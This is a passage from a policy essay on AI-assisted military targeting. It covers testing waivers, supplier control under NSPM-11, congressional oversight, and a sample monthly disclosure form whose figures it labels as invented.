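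That delay could lead to deaths. If a new version were better at spotting outdated database entries like the one at Minab, the targeting staff would have to use the older, worse version for the two extra weeks of testing. A commander should be able to waive the test in an emergency, as long as Congress learns of the waiver promptly and the evaluators finish the test afterwards.

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is right, and an outside reviewer with a veto over targets would blur that responsibility, but none of the five proposals creates such a veto. Logs would help commanders hold their staff to account, and could clear an officer who had reasonably relied on a summary that left something out.

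Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive under President Biden, is not very worried about the new revision, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Armed forces have a strong incentive to avoid weapons that fail or endanger their own troops, but a weaker one when an error kills foreign civilians and nobody traces it to the software. Horowitz also sees an opportunity for Congress to require human judgement over the use of force by law.

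The most persuasive of these replies is that elected governments, not suppliers, should set the limits. Company leaders such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk are not elected, a company can change its terms for commercial reasons, and a pilot should not have to wonder whether a supplier approves of the mission. NSPM-11 therefore tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that American forces depend on. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns that agencies must also end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but even Judge Lin accepted that the department may choose another supplier.

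However, this argument also supports stronger public oversight. If suppliers may not set limits and cannot see the logs, elected officials, including members of Congress, have to set the limits and check the logs themselves. The president's supporters can fairly answer that the Constitution makes him commander in chief, which gives Congress little say over particular targets. But the Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and lawmakers need to know what the software does to use that power sensibly. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urges Congress to use this power in the 2027 defence bill.

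### A model disclosure

The Pentagon could remove most of the ambiguity in a sentence like Stanley's with a form of about ten lines. The figures in the example below are invented, and "Model X" stands for a supplier's name and an exact version number.

1. Period: 1 to 30 June. Published 90 days later.
2. Targets struck: 2,000. A site with several aimpoints counts once.
3. Model: Model X, available to targeting staff from 4 June.
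4. Intelligence summarisation: 900 of the target folders contained a summary by Model X.
5. Decision support: Model X proposed or ranked 240 of the targets struck. Officers rejected 31 others that it had proposed or ranked.
6. Aiming: Model X supplied no coordinates to any weapon.
7. Approval: an officer approved every target. For 1,700 of them, the officer could open the source reports.
8. Civilian harm: auditors examined Model X's output after six strikes and found a relevant error in one.
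9. Unknown: the logs are incomplete for 85 targets.
10. Basis: the head of the targeting staff checked these figures against the system's logs and signed under penalty of perjury.

A target can appear in both line 4 and line 5, because a model may summarise the reports on a building and then rank the building. Line 9 separates strikes with missing records from strikes without AI, which Central Command failed to do in its replies to Airwars. Someone who has seen the logs signs line 10, so a court would not have to guess how the figures reached a senior official in Washington.

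An enemy would learn from this form that American officers use a language model and roughly how often, but not which buildings they watched or which sources they trusted. In a small operation, even totals could reveal sensitive details. If US forces had struck only seven targets in a month, an enemy might work out which one the auditors had questioned. The Pentagon could avoid this by combining months until the total reached, say, 100.

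Officials could still manipulate the categories, for example by describing a ranked list as a search result and counting it in line 4. The form would need a rule that any output that proposes or ranks targets counts as decision support, whatever the product is called. It would also need separate entries for image-recognition models and other software, or a reader might conclude that an officer had found a target unaided when a different program had suggested it.
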